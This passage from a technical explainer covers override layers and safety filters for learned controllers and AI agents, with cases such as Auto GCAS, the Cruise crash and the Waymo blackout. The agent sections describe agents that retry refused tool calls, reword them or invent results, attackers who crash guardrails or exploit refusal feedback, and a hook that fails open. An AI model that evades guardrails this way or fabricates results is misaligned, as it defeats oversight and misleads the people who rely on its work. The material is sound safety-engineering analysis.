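Ogri and colleagues also changed when the filter computes. Their version starts a computation while the current command still has enough margin to last through the delay, or when that command differs too much from the one the controller requests. It ran 142 computations in two minutes, only four of them for safety, while a filter that computed continuously ran 2,401. The guarantee assumes an exact reading of the spacecraft's state and a known maximum computing time.

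The maximum computing time is hard to establish on modern hardware. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that computing times often have a long tail, with a few runs taking far longer than most. Designing for the slowest conceivable run wastes capacity, so they propose measuring how much harm particular patterns of missed deadlines would do.

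When a result is late, control software commonly repeats the previous command or sends zero. If an override layer did this in a car heading for an obstacle, the car would continue as before or coast, and would not stop in time. Braking whenever a result is late would be safer in front of an obstacle but would cause a false intervention every time the computer was slow on an empty road. A compromise is to tolerate a limited number of consecutive late results and increase the trigger distance to match. At 20 metres per second and ten checks a second, tolerating three late results adds 6 metres to the trigger distance.

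### Switching back and forth

The layer also needs a rule for when to give control back. If it gives control back as soon as the danger has passed, the learned model may propose the same action again, and control can flip between the model and the fallback many times a second. This switching can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

One remedy, called hysteresis, is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. The car's layer might start braking when the spare distance falls below 2 metres but release the brakes only when it exceeds 10. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a Simplex design that returns control only when the system is well inside the region from which the fallback can recover.

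Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time that the fallback stays in control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues used one for a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its planned path. The layer switched between a controller trained by reinforcement learning and a simple fallback that steers towards a point on the path ahead. The researchers simulated the fallback about 1.2 million times from different starting positions. Its slowest recovery from the states they accepted as safe took 12.45 seconds, so they made that the dwell time. They also moved the trigger 5 centimetres earlier, because the robot can travel that far between checks.

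| Result on a simulated square track | Learned controller alone | Fallback alone | Both, with the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Furthest from the path | 1.38 m | 0.54 m | 0.71 m |
| Average speed | 0.73 m/s | 0.49 m/s | 0.49 m/s |

The layer kept the robot within its limit, but the robot was no faster than with the fallback alone. Jäger and colleagues attribute the slowness partly to the long dwell time and partly to a cautious trigger. On a gently curving track, the layer barely slowed the robot.

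They also tested a learned controller whose training they had deliberately cut short. It strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path on its own, but no more than 0.94 metres with the layer. That was within the limit but more than the 0.68 metres predicted by simulations of the fallback. The track had sharper turns than the simulated paths.

A dwell time also prolongs false interventions. If a sensor error lasting a twentieth of a second triggers this robot's layer, the fallback still keeps control for 12.45 seconds.

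### What false interventions cost

Suppose a car's layer checks ten proposals a second and wrongly rejects one acceptable proposal in 100,000. In 1,000 hours of driving, it makes 36 million checks and intervenes wrongly 360 times. If one real hazard arises in that time and the layer catches it, only one of its 361 interventions is warranted, or about 0.3 per cent.

The layer may still be worth having. If one false intervention in 1,000 causes harm, the 360 false interventions cause 0.36 harms on average, while the one warranted intervention prevents one harm. The layer then prevents more harm than it causes, provided the harms are equally serious.

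This balance depends on how often real hazards arise. If a better planner reduces them to one in 10,000 hours, the same layer causes 3.6 harms for each one it prevents. The layer causes as many harms as it prevents when there is one hazard in about 2,800 hours. Improving the learned model can therefore make the layer do more harm than good, unless engineers also reduce its false alarms.

False alarms tend to come in clusters, but the calculation treats each one as a separate event. A low sun or a metal bridge can trigger false alarms on many checks in a row, so the 360 false rejections might be 36 episodes lasting a second each. That would mean fewer interventions, but more dangerous ones. Braking at 8 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second slows the car by less than 1 metre per second, whereas braking for a full second slows it by 8 metres per second (29 km/h), possibly with another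 car close behind.

Clustering also weakens the popular remedy of waiting for several rejections in a row before acting. If false alarms were independent, requiring three rejections would eliminate nearly all of them and delay action by 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres of road. But a false alarm that lasts a second would still trigger the layer, and waiting long enough to outlast it would take 20 metres.

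### How many safe actions do learned filters refuse?

Some filters that assess safety from camera images cannot achieve a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Many of these filters use a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of actions. The world model compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a latent. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent, a filter that uses only the latent must accept an action in both or refuse it in both.

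*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions such filters refuse. In the simulation, a planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. A filter could detect the block only through the camera, because the ball's position and speed readings did not reveal it. The filter checked each action and braked the ball if it refused the action. It had final authority over the planner but was only partly rule-based, because it accepted or refused each action by comparing a trained classifier's score with a fixed threshold.

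The researchers compared three inputs to the classifier: the planner's latent, the latent of a world model also trained to predict safety, and the output of a separate image encoder trained only on safety. They set each threshold to let through about 2 per cent of unsafe actions, so that they could compare the filters at the same rate of missed interventions.

They also measured how well each latent separated safe actions from unsafe ones, by sorting similar latents and actions into cells. If a cell contains both kinds, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse the safe actions to stop the unsafe ones. The share of safe actions that fall in mixed cells is therefore the lowest share such a filter can refuse without accepting any unsafe action in the data. The classifiers refused fewer safe actions because they could make finer distinctions within a cell.

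| Result | Planner's latent | Latent also trained on safety | Separate safety encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe actions in mixed cells | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted where the block was the danger | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37 per cent of runs and the block in 11 per cent. The filter with the separate encoder reduced wall collisions to 6 per cent and block collisions to 1 per cent, and the planner still reached as many goals overall. The other two filters led to even fewer wall collisions, probably in part because they left the ball stuck in more than 60 per cent of the runs with a reachable goal.

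The filter that used the planner's latent met the 2 per cent target for the overall miss rate but let through 15 per cent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, since that latent barely recorded where the block was.

Stricter thresholds made the differences larger. When the researchers allowed only 0.2 per cent of unsafe actions through, the filter on the planner's latent refused 67 per cent of safe actions and the one with the separate encoder refused 28 per cent. When they allowed 20 per cent through, both filters refused about 4 per cent of safe actions. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block still refused 26 per cent of safe actions when 2 per cent of unsafe actions were allowed through, so missing information was not the only cause of refusals.

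The study covers one maze and one world model. The refusal rates come from random actions, 17 per cent of which were unsafe, so they do not predict how often a filter would interrupt a competent driver.

### Why operators switch layers off

In the example with 360 false interventions, an operator would experience a false intervention about every three hours and a warranted one every 1,000 hours. An operator who dismissed every intervention as false would be right 99.7 per cent of the time. Even the warranted intervention might look like a false alarm, because no crash followed.

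Delaying the layer, loosening its threshold or switching it off immediately reduces unwanted interventions, but the harm appears only when a real hazard arises. Uber's system, for example, delayed emergency braking by suppressing it for one second. Final authority over the learned model does not prevent such changes, because the people who run the system can still adjust the layer's settings.

Military pilots reacted similarly to early ground-warning systems. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reports that after a decade of work on such systems, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground was still the US Air Force's leading cause of aircraft losses. It identifies excessive nuisance warnings as the systems' main limitation, since pilots quickly learned to ignore them. Pilots cannot ignore a system that takes over the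 controls, but they can switch it off.

The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, "do not interfere" means pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons against ground targets, perform combat manoeuvres and fly in close formation without the system stepping in.

In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers used the results to set a limit for automatic recoveries. A recovery counts as free of nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

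The system therefore has a 1.5-second window to act between annoying the pilot by stepping in too early and letting the aircraft crash by stepping in too late. In the May 2016 rescue, the F-16 was descending at more than 900 feet per second, so the window corresponded to roughly 1,400 feet of height. Errors in the aircraft's position, the terrain map and the predicted recovery must all fit within that window. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers reduced nuisance recoveries and extended protection by adjusting the predictions, the recoveries, the height margins and the pilot's controls.

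Other rules limit interference. The system doesn't intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, and it ends a recovery as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Pilots can select smaller safety margins for low flying, but these give less protection. The recovery is always the same manoeuvre (roll level, then pull up at 5g), which pilots recognise from their training.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The manufacturer's figure does not include false recoveries, so it cannot show how well the nuisance limit has worked. Pilots have at least left the system on often enough for it to save some of them. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of jet.

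## Choosing what happens after an override

When an override layer rejects the model's proposed action, the system has to do something else, and the substitute can be as harmful as the original. Stopping a vehicle is usually safe on a quiet street but not on a level crossing. Pulling over works if there is somewhere to go and nobody is in the way. Refusing a tool call is harmless if the agent has changed nothing yet, and asking a human helps only if someone answers in time.

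Designers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a fallback should reach. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the term and requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has arguably failed to reach safety on its own.

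### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and published its analysis with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

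| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −0.78 | The woman lands in the car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A check on the wheels' rotation orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

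To avoid the first impact, the car would have had to start braking the moment the woman landed in its lane, and Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and looked before driving on.

The car drove on because its software chose a response based on the estimated severity of the collision. A collision detection system compared several streams of data with a threshold that varied with circumstances. Once the data crossed it, the system estimated severity from what the car had hit and where. A frontal collision with a person would have led to an emergency stop. A side collision counted as less serious and led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves out of traffic before it parks.

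The system inferred where the impact had occurred from the object's tracked position just before it. By then the woman was so close and so low that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It had also stopped tracking her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this didn't affect the response, because the system was designed to treat everything other than vehicles and large objects as a person. The design had no similar safeguard against errors about where the impact had occurred.

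The second error was in Cruise's map. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and moved the car to find another. With either the correct point of impact or the correct lane edge, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a sign that the car could no longer drive properly. This check did not involve detecting people, but Koopman notes that without it, the car might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent calls the final stop "immediate", but it took three seconds, and Koopman matches it to a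 mode in which the car slows down gradually.

The published analysis does not establish how far fixed rules were to blame. According to the analysis, the car used deep learning to predict other road users' movements. But most of the collision detector's inputs and three tables in the section on collision responses are redacted, and the visible text does not show whether any part of the detector was learned. The last step, from an estimated severity to a prescribed manoeuvre, appears to be a fixed rule. The pullover did not have final authority, since the wheel check could stop it, but it could begin without approval from inside or outside the car.

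Koopman criticises the design for moving a car a twentieth of a second after it had stopped on top of something its software had treated as possibly a person. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when the pullover was already under way. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until its software has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath the car. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have automated the pullover because the public had criticised its cars for getting stranded and blocking traffic.

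Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company said the defect could make a car pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", which could happen after a collision with someone low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise said that with its update the car would have stayed still in the crash that prompted the change, but that leaves open how the new rule would handle a car that stops on a railway line after a minor bump. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

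### The Waymo blackout

In San Francisco two years later, Waymo's cars did wait for remote staff, and the waiting caused harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they do not move until they get an answer.

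Asking staff for confirmation is an easy precaution when one car meets one broken light. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions on streets that were already crowded.

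According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, the outage began to affect signals around noon, requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, which is a stop of at least two minutes from which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops. The total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in congested traffic, and Waymo says it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

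SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and others obstructed fire crews at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage, and that staff busy with emergencies probably left many incidents unrecorded. The backlog of requests cannot explain every incident, because a Waymo obstructed one of the fire crews at about 2:20 pm, well before requests surged.

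It is unclear from Waymo's accounts whether a fixed rule or a learned estimate of uncertainty triggered each request. As a deliberate precaution, the car then waited until a person answered or someone moved it by hand. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because the company should have stopped the service earlier. That is a fair criticism of the hour before the suspension, but Waymo had also designed the software to make a car wait at a junction when it got no answer.

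No later official document independently establishes the cause. The county transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to say how many remote workers it has for each car. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. In August, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but has no section on the outage, although the commission had questioned Waymo about the blackout in the same proceeding. New state rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State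 DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*.

### How a fallback fails across a fleet

Queue arithmetic explains why a precaution can work for years and then fail within an hour. Waymo's staffing is secret, so suppose a company has 800 cars and enough remote workers to answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends about one request an hour, or about 13 a minute across the fleet, and workers answer nearly all of them immediately.

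In a blackout, each car might send the staff a request after every ten minutes of driving. If all 800 cars were moving, they would make 80 requests a minute, twice what the staff can handle, so a backlog would build up. Cars waiting for an answer make no new requests, so the backlog stops growing once only 400 cars are driving, because they make the 40 requests a minute that the staff can handle. The other 400 stand still, each waiting about ten minutes for its answer.

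average wait = (number of cars ÷ requests answered per minute) − minutes of driving between requests

With 1,600 cars and the same staff, the wait rises to 30 minutes and three-quarters of the fleet is stationary. This is why San Francisco's agencies asked the regulator for emergency plans that grow with the fleet. A test of one car or 50 would not reveal the problem, because the wait stays close to zero until requests exceed what the staff can answer.

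Real queues can be worse than this calculation suggests because a stopped car blocks others, which then stop and request help. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some Waymos were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each request separately. A disaster that cut the phone networks as well as the power could leave every car without a response from staff.

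Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which in effect answers the question once for hundreds of cars, so they send fewer requests. This works only if someone recognises the event and marks the right area, and it doesn't help when a different event makes every car send some other request. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that, after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

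A more general remedy is to give the request a time limit and a second fallback. A car that has waited a minute at a dark signal could cross as it would at a four-way stop, or turn off and park. The right response depends on why the car made the request. After a collision, when someone may be under the car, a long wait is better than a guess. At a dark signal that thousands of other cars have crossed safely, waiting is probably more dangerous than crossing.

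### When no correction is possible

Safety filters also have fallback problems, because sometimes no available command satisfies the safety condition. In the earlier example, a car at 20 metres per second needed 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle first appears at 24 metres, the filter's formula (with γ at 4 per second) requires braking at 9.6 metres per second squared, but the brakes can provide only 8.

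The optimisation software then returns an error instead of a command, and the car's next action depends on the surrounding code. If that code repeats the last command, which was to hold speed, the car hits the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Full braking would not prevent the collision, but it would cut the impact speed to 4 metres per second (14 km/h). Uber's software in Tempe was similarly not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

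Engineers often deal with this by softening the condition. The filter may violate it, but each violation adds a penalty to the quantity the filter minimises, so the filter picks the command that comes closest to satisfying the condition. With the obstacle at 24 metres, that command is full braking.

Softening is riskier when two conditions conflict. For example, an obstacle ahead may require braking at 5.6 metres per second squared or more, while a lorry close behind makes anything above 4 unsafe. If the filter penalises the square of each violation equally, it brakes at 4.8, which satisfies neither condition and could lead to two collisions. If it gives the obstacle nine times as much weight as the lorry, it brakes at 5.44. The weights therefore affect which harm the filter does more to avoid, though an engineer may have chosen them only to make the software run smoothly. An explicit order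 of priority is safer where the designers can say which collision would be worse.

### Filters that create a standstill

A filter can also satisfy its condition at every moment and still trap the system. For example, a delivery robot's charging point might be ten metres behind a long, straight wall. The planner's output is always a motion directly towards the charging point. Near the wall, the filter removes the part of the motion that would cause a collision and keeps the sideways part. The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the charging point, where the sideways part is zero and the robot stops. If someone pushes it a little to one side, it slides back.

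Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) analysed this effect in *Control Barrier Function-Based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. They showed that a controller combining a barrier function with a second function that draws the system towards its goal can add resting points at the edge of the forbidden region, even for simple linear systems with only one such region. They also derived the conditions under which such a point attracts the system from nearby states, as the wall does in the example.

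Whether small random movements would free a stuck robot depends on the shape of the obstacle. They would free it from a round pillar, where a slight nudge to the side grows into a motion that carries the robot around, but not from the wall. Reis and colleagues extended the controller's optimisation problem so that it avoids unwanted resting points at the edge of the safe region. A simpler approach is to monitor progress and request a new route from the planner if the robot has hardly moved for, say, 20 seconds. That works only if the planner can find a route that first leads away from the goal.

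A standstill is easy to miss in safety statistics because the robot hits nothing and the filter reports no violation. The harm depends on where the robot stops. It can endanger people if it is stuck in a fire exit, whereas beside a warehouse wall it delays a parcel.

### Agents stopped halfway

Refusing a software agent's tool call prevents the forbidden action, but it does not undo any earlier actions in the same task that have already taken effect. Suppose an agent has to move a customer to a different hotel. It cancels the old booking, which the rules allow, and then tries to make the new one. The new hotel costs more than the agent may spend, so the guardrail correctly refuses, and the customer has no room for the night.

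A guardrail that checks one call at a time cannot prevent this, because the cancellation on its own satisfies the policy. The policy could require a replacement booking before any cancellation, but someone would have to foresee the problem and write a similar rule for every such task.

Databases have a standard solution, the transaction, which makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all. If the guardrail blocks the last change, the database discards the earlier ones. This works well inside one database, but not for an email that has already been sent or for bookings with two hotel companies, whose systems will not keep a transaction open while an agent decides what to do.

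*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a different method for such cases. Each step of a long task is paired with an action that compensates for it, and if a later step fails, the software runs these actions in reverse order. The agent would rebook the old hotel. Compensation is often imperfect, since the hotel may have rented the room to someone else or raised the price. The guardrail must also permit the compensating actions. A layer that denies by default might let an agent cancel a booking but block it from rebooking, because nobody wrote a rule for undoing a cancellation.

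A refusal is better if it comes before the agent has changed anything. The agent can submit its whole plan so that the guardrail can check every call before the first one runs. The guardrail still has to check each call again just before it runs, because prices and account balances may have changed. It also helps to put the steps that are hardest to undo last. If the agent books the new hotel before cancelling the old one, a refusal leaves the customer with the old room.

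### Endless retries

After a guardrail refuses an action, an agent often tries again. Retrying makes sense if the guardrail briefly could not reach a database or if the agent can obtain a missing confirmation, but it is useless if the policy forbids the action altogether. If the guardrail returns "denied" in all three cases, the agent can't tell them apart, so it may repeat the call, reword it, look for another tool or, in some cases, invent a result.

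In the LeanGuard tests, the guardrail blocked about a quarter fewer calls when its refusals included feedback. This may be because explanations prevent pointless attempts, but Sankar and colleagues did not count retries separately. Attackers can also use an explanation to learn which condition to get around, so a guardrail may need to explain fraud rules in less detail than procedural rules.

A limit on attempts is a sensible second defence. If it counts only identical calls, an agent can evade it by changing one word each time. It can also flag legitimate repetition, as the ClawsBench check described earlier did when an agent had good reason to reread a list. Counting refusals in a task avoids that false alarm. After five refusals, for example, the guardrail could end the task, undo what it can and pass the case to a person. With thousands of agents, though, one faulty rule could send every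 task to the same few people, creating a queue like the one Waymo's staff faced.

Retries are especially risky after a lost reply. If a guardrail forwards a payment and then times out before the bank replies, it may report a failure although the money has moved. If the agent then tries again, it pays twice. Payment systems commonly prevent this by attaching a unique identifier to each intended payment, so the bank can recognise a repeated request and return the original result. The identifier has to stay the same across attempts, so ordinary software should create it rather than a language model, which might generate a new one each time.

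### When the layer itself crashes

The override layer is software too, and it can crash, freeze or lose its connection. It fails open if actions then go through unchecked, and fails closed if everything stops. Auto GCAS fails open when a supporting subsystem stops working, while LeanGuard fails closed when a fact it needs is missing.

Suppose a car's override layer crashes and takes ten seconds to restart, and a hazard that only the layer would catch arises once in 1,000 hours. The chance of such a hazard during the restart is about 1 in 360,000. If an emergency stop on a motorway causes harm one time in 1,000, failing open, which lets the model drive unchecked during the restart, is about 360 times safer than stopping. The two risks are equal only if the restart takes an hour.

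This calculation assumes that the layer's crashes are unrelated to hazards. But a scene unusual enough to crash the layer may well be one the learned model also handles badly. If even one crash in 100 coincides with a real hazard, stopping becomes ten times safer than driving on. For agents, the assumption can fail completely, because an attacker who learns that a malformed file crashes the guardrail will send that file before the malicious instruction. Failing closed is therefore the better default for tool calls that move money, delete data or send information out, while harmless reads can often continue.

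Developers don't always choose the default deliberately. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Code describes hooks, which are programs that users can set to run before a tool call. A hook blocks the call by ending with exit code 2. If it ends with any other error code, the call proceeds. An ordinary crash in a Python program produces exit code 1, so a hook that works in every test can still fail open when an unexpected input crashes it.

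Failing closed also requires a mechanism outside the layer, because a crashed program cannot carry out its own fallback. In a car, the layer can send the brake controller a signal every tenth of a second, and the controller can begin to slow the car when several signals in a row fail to arrive. For an agent, the guardrail alone can hold the payment credentials, so that no payment is possible while the guardrail is down.

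There are also options between carrying on and stopping dead. The analysis that Cruise published includes the company's five levels of response to faults in its own hardware and software:

| Level | Fault | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
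| 3 | Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over to a safe place |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Use the backup system to slow gradually and steer away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The responses become simpler as more of the car fails. Pulling over requires working perception, an accurate map and a correct estimate of what surrounds the car, whereas stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes. In October 2023, Cruise's car had no hardware fault or software crash that Exponent could find, so it could still pull over, but two of the things that pulling over depends on were wrong.

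A faulty update can crash the override layer in every vehicle at once. If each car then stops in its lane, the company has caused a situation like the blackout, except that a person cannot simply tell the cars to drive on. Installing updates on a few cars at a time limits the damage.

The override layer also needs a rule for restarting after a crash. A layer that crashed while braking for an obstacle may restart with no record of having intervened and immediately return control to the planner. A guardrail that has lost its event log will block an order change the customer has already approved. If it restores an old copy of the log, it may accept an approval the customer has since withdrawn.

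## How the learned model changes in response to the layer

An override layer can change what a learned model proposes, as well as what the system does. This can happen when engineers train the model with the layer switched on, or retrain it on records that include overrides. A language-model agent also adjusts its next attempt in response to the layer's refusals. If the proposals change, the layer's rates of missed and false interventions may no longer apply, because engineers measured them on earlier proposals. The model's own test results can also become outdated, because the layer's changes to its commands can lead to situations that didn't arise when the model ran without the layer.

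### What a model learns from a blocked action

Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which an override complicates because the model chose one action and the system carried out another. Suppose a car's planner proposes to hold speed towards an obstacle and the layer brakes instead. The training software can record the event in several ways:

| Recorded action | Recorded result | What the planner learns |
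| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | Safe stop | Braking is safe here, but nothing about holding speed |
| Hold speed | Safe stop | Holding speed ends well, which is true only while the layer is on |
| Hold speed | Penalty | Holding speed is a bad choice here |

Recording only the braking can leave a permanent gap in what the planner learns. For example, the planner might start with an estimated value of 0 for every action and lose one point for the delay each time the car brakes. After some overrides, its estimate for braking is −1, but its estimate for holding speed is still 0 because the car never carried out that action. The planner therefore keeps proposing to hold speed, the layer keeps braking, and nobody notices a problem until the layer is off.

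Researchers give different advice about which action to record when the layer overrides the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning the value of actions from what the system actually did, because that action produced the outcome. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) says that on-policy methods, which learn from the model's own current choices, must record the proposed action. Pairing the proposed action with the outcome is consistent if the layer counts as part of the model's surroundings. For example, if a car's model proposes holding speed and a working layer brakes instead, the proposal leads to a safe stop.

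How a model responds to an override layer also depends on its learning method. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proved that some methods, including the widely used Q-learning, converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the model's actions. Methods that only compare total rewards adapt to the modifications instead. A model that ignores overrides has no incentive to avoid them, which is reassuring, but it would also ignore damage to its own motors. Q-learning converges only if it tries every action often enough, and a shield that always blocks a dangerous action prevents that.

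### Removing the shield after training

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested what happens when the shield is removed after training. The researchers trained neural networks to play a two-player version of Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocked corridors that were too risky. In some training runs, the network also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. Each trained network then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

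| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield blocking risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| The same shield, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield blocking risks above 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the shield was removed, the network trained with it failed to win 302 games, more than twice as many as the network trained without it. Penalties closed between a quarter and a half of that gap. With the shield on, the training method made little difference, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. The results don't show how much a second training run would have differed.

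The researchers suggest that the penalties worked poorly because the shield blocks actions that might cause a collision several moves later. The network loses points when nothing nearby looks dangerous, so it may have trouble learning why the action was wrong.

Penalties worked much better in an experiment by Phan and colleagues, who trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum. In one condition, the software replaced each unsafe action with the fallback's action and recorded only the replacement. In the other, it recorded the rejected action with a penalty and used the fallback to end the run safely, without training on the fallback's actions. Each network then had 1,000 test runs of up to 500 steps, and a run ended early if the network proposed an unsafe action.

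The networks trained on replacements failed all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, while the penalised networks failed none. Both results held for two learning methods. One method is on-policy, and *Safety Filtering While Training* would call recording the replacement a mistake in that case. The other isn't on-policy, but it failed just as badly when trained on replacements. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against learning only from replacements, and weaker evidence against training behind a shield in general. The pendulum's rule checks only one step ahead, which may be why its penalties were easier to learn from than those in Snake.

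Another approach is to withdraw the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, because a model can come to rely too heavily on a shield that is then suddenly removed. As the probability falls, the model's bad choices begin to have consequences. This suits cases where those consequences are not dangerous, or where training takes place in simulation.

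In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a humanoid robot to work without its filter. In simulation, a barrier-function filter corrected the robot's commands while an extra reward term encouraged it to propose safe ones. The real robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no filter running. Removing the filter saves the robot's limited computing time, but it also gives up the override layer's main advantage, which is final authority over the network. The robot's safety then depends on what the network learned.

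### Adding the layer afterwards

Engineers often add an override layer to a model that trained without one, so the model has learned nothing about being overridden. For example, a planner that during training always began braking well before reaching an obstacle may never have been stationary 1.5 metres behind one. An emergency stop can leave it in that position, where its next proposal is little better than a guess.

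A planner can also repeatedly undo the layer's work. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which a model unaware of its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, which made the system oscillate. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports that adding a filter to a controller that is stable on its own can make the system circle endlessly or drift without limit. Chen, Mestres and colleagues, who wrote the paper, removed unwanted resting points in simulated obstacle courses by tuning the controller and filter together. They used simple linear controllers, so the problem can occur without a neural network.

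Evidence is mixed on whether it is better to train behind the layer from the start. In the Snake tests with neural networks, adding the shield after training worked as well as training with it. But a simpler learner won 96 of 100 shielded games if it had trained behind the shield and only 54 if it had not. That learner's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to avoid the other snake. Losing games to collisions during unshielded training may have distorted how it valued apples, and this may explain the gap better than unfamiliar situations do.

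Retraining a model on its own overrides gave clearer results. Phan and colleagues ran their simulated rover from 10,000 starting positions, and the fallback took over in 456 runs. While the fallback drove, the software simulated one step of what the network would have done and retrained the network on the result, penalizing each unsafe proposal. The researchers then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions.

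| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made a proposal the layer would reject | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
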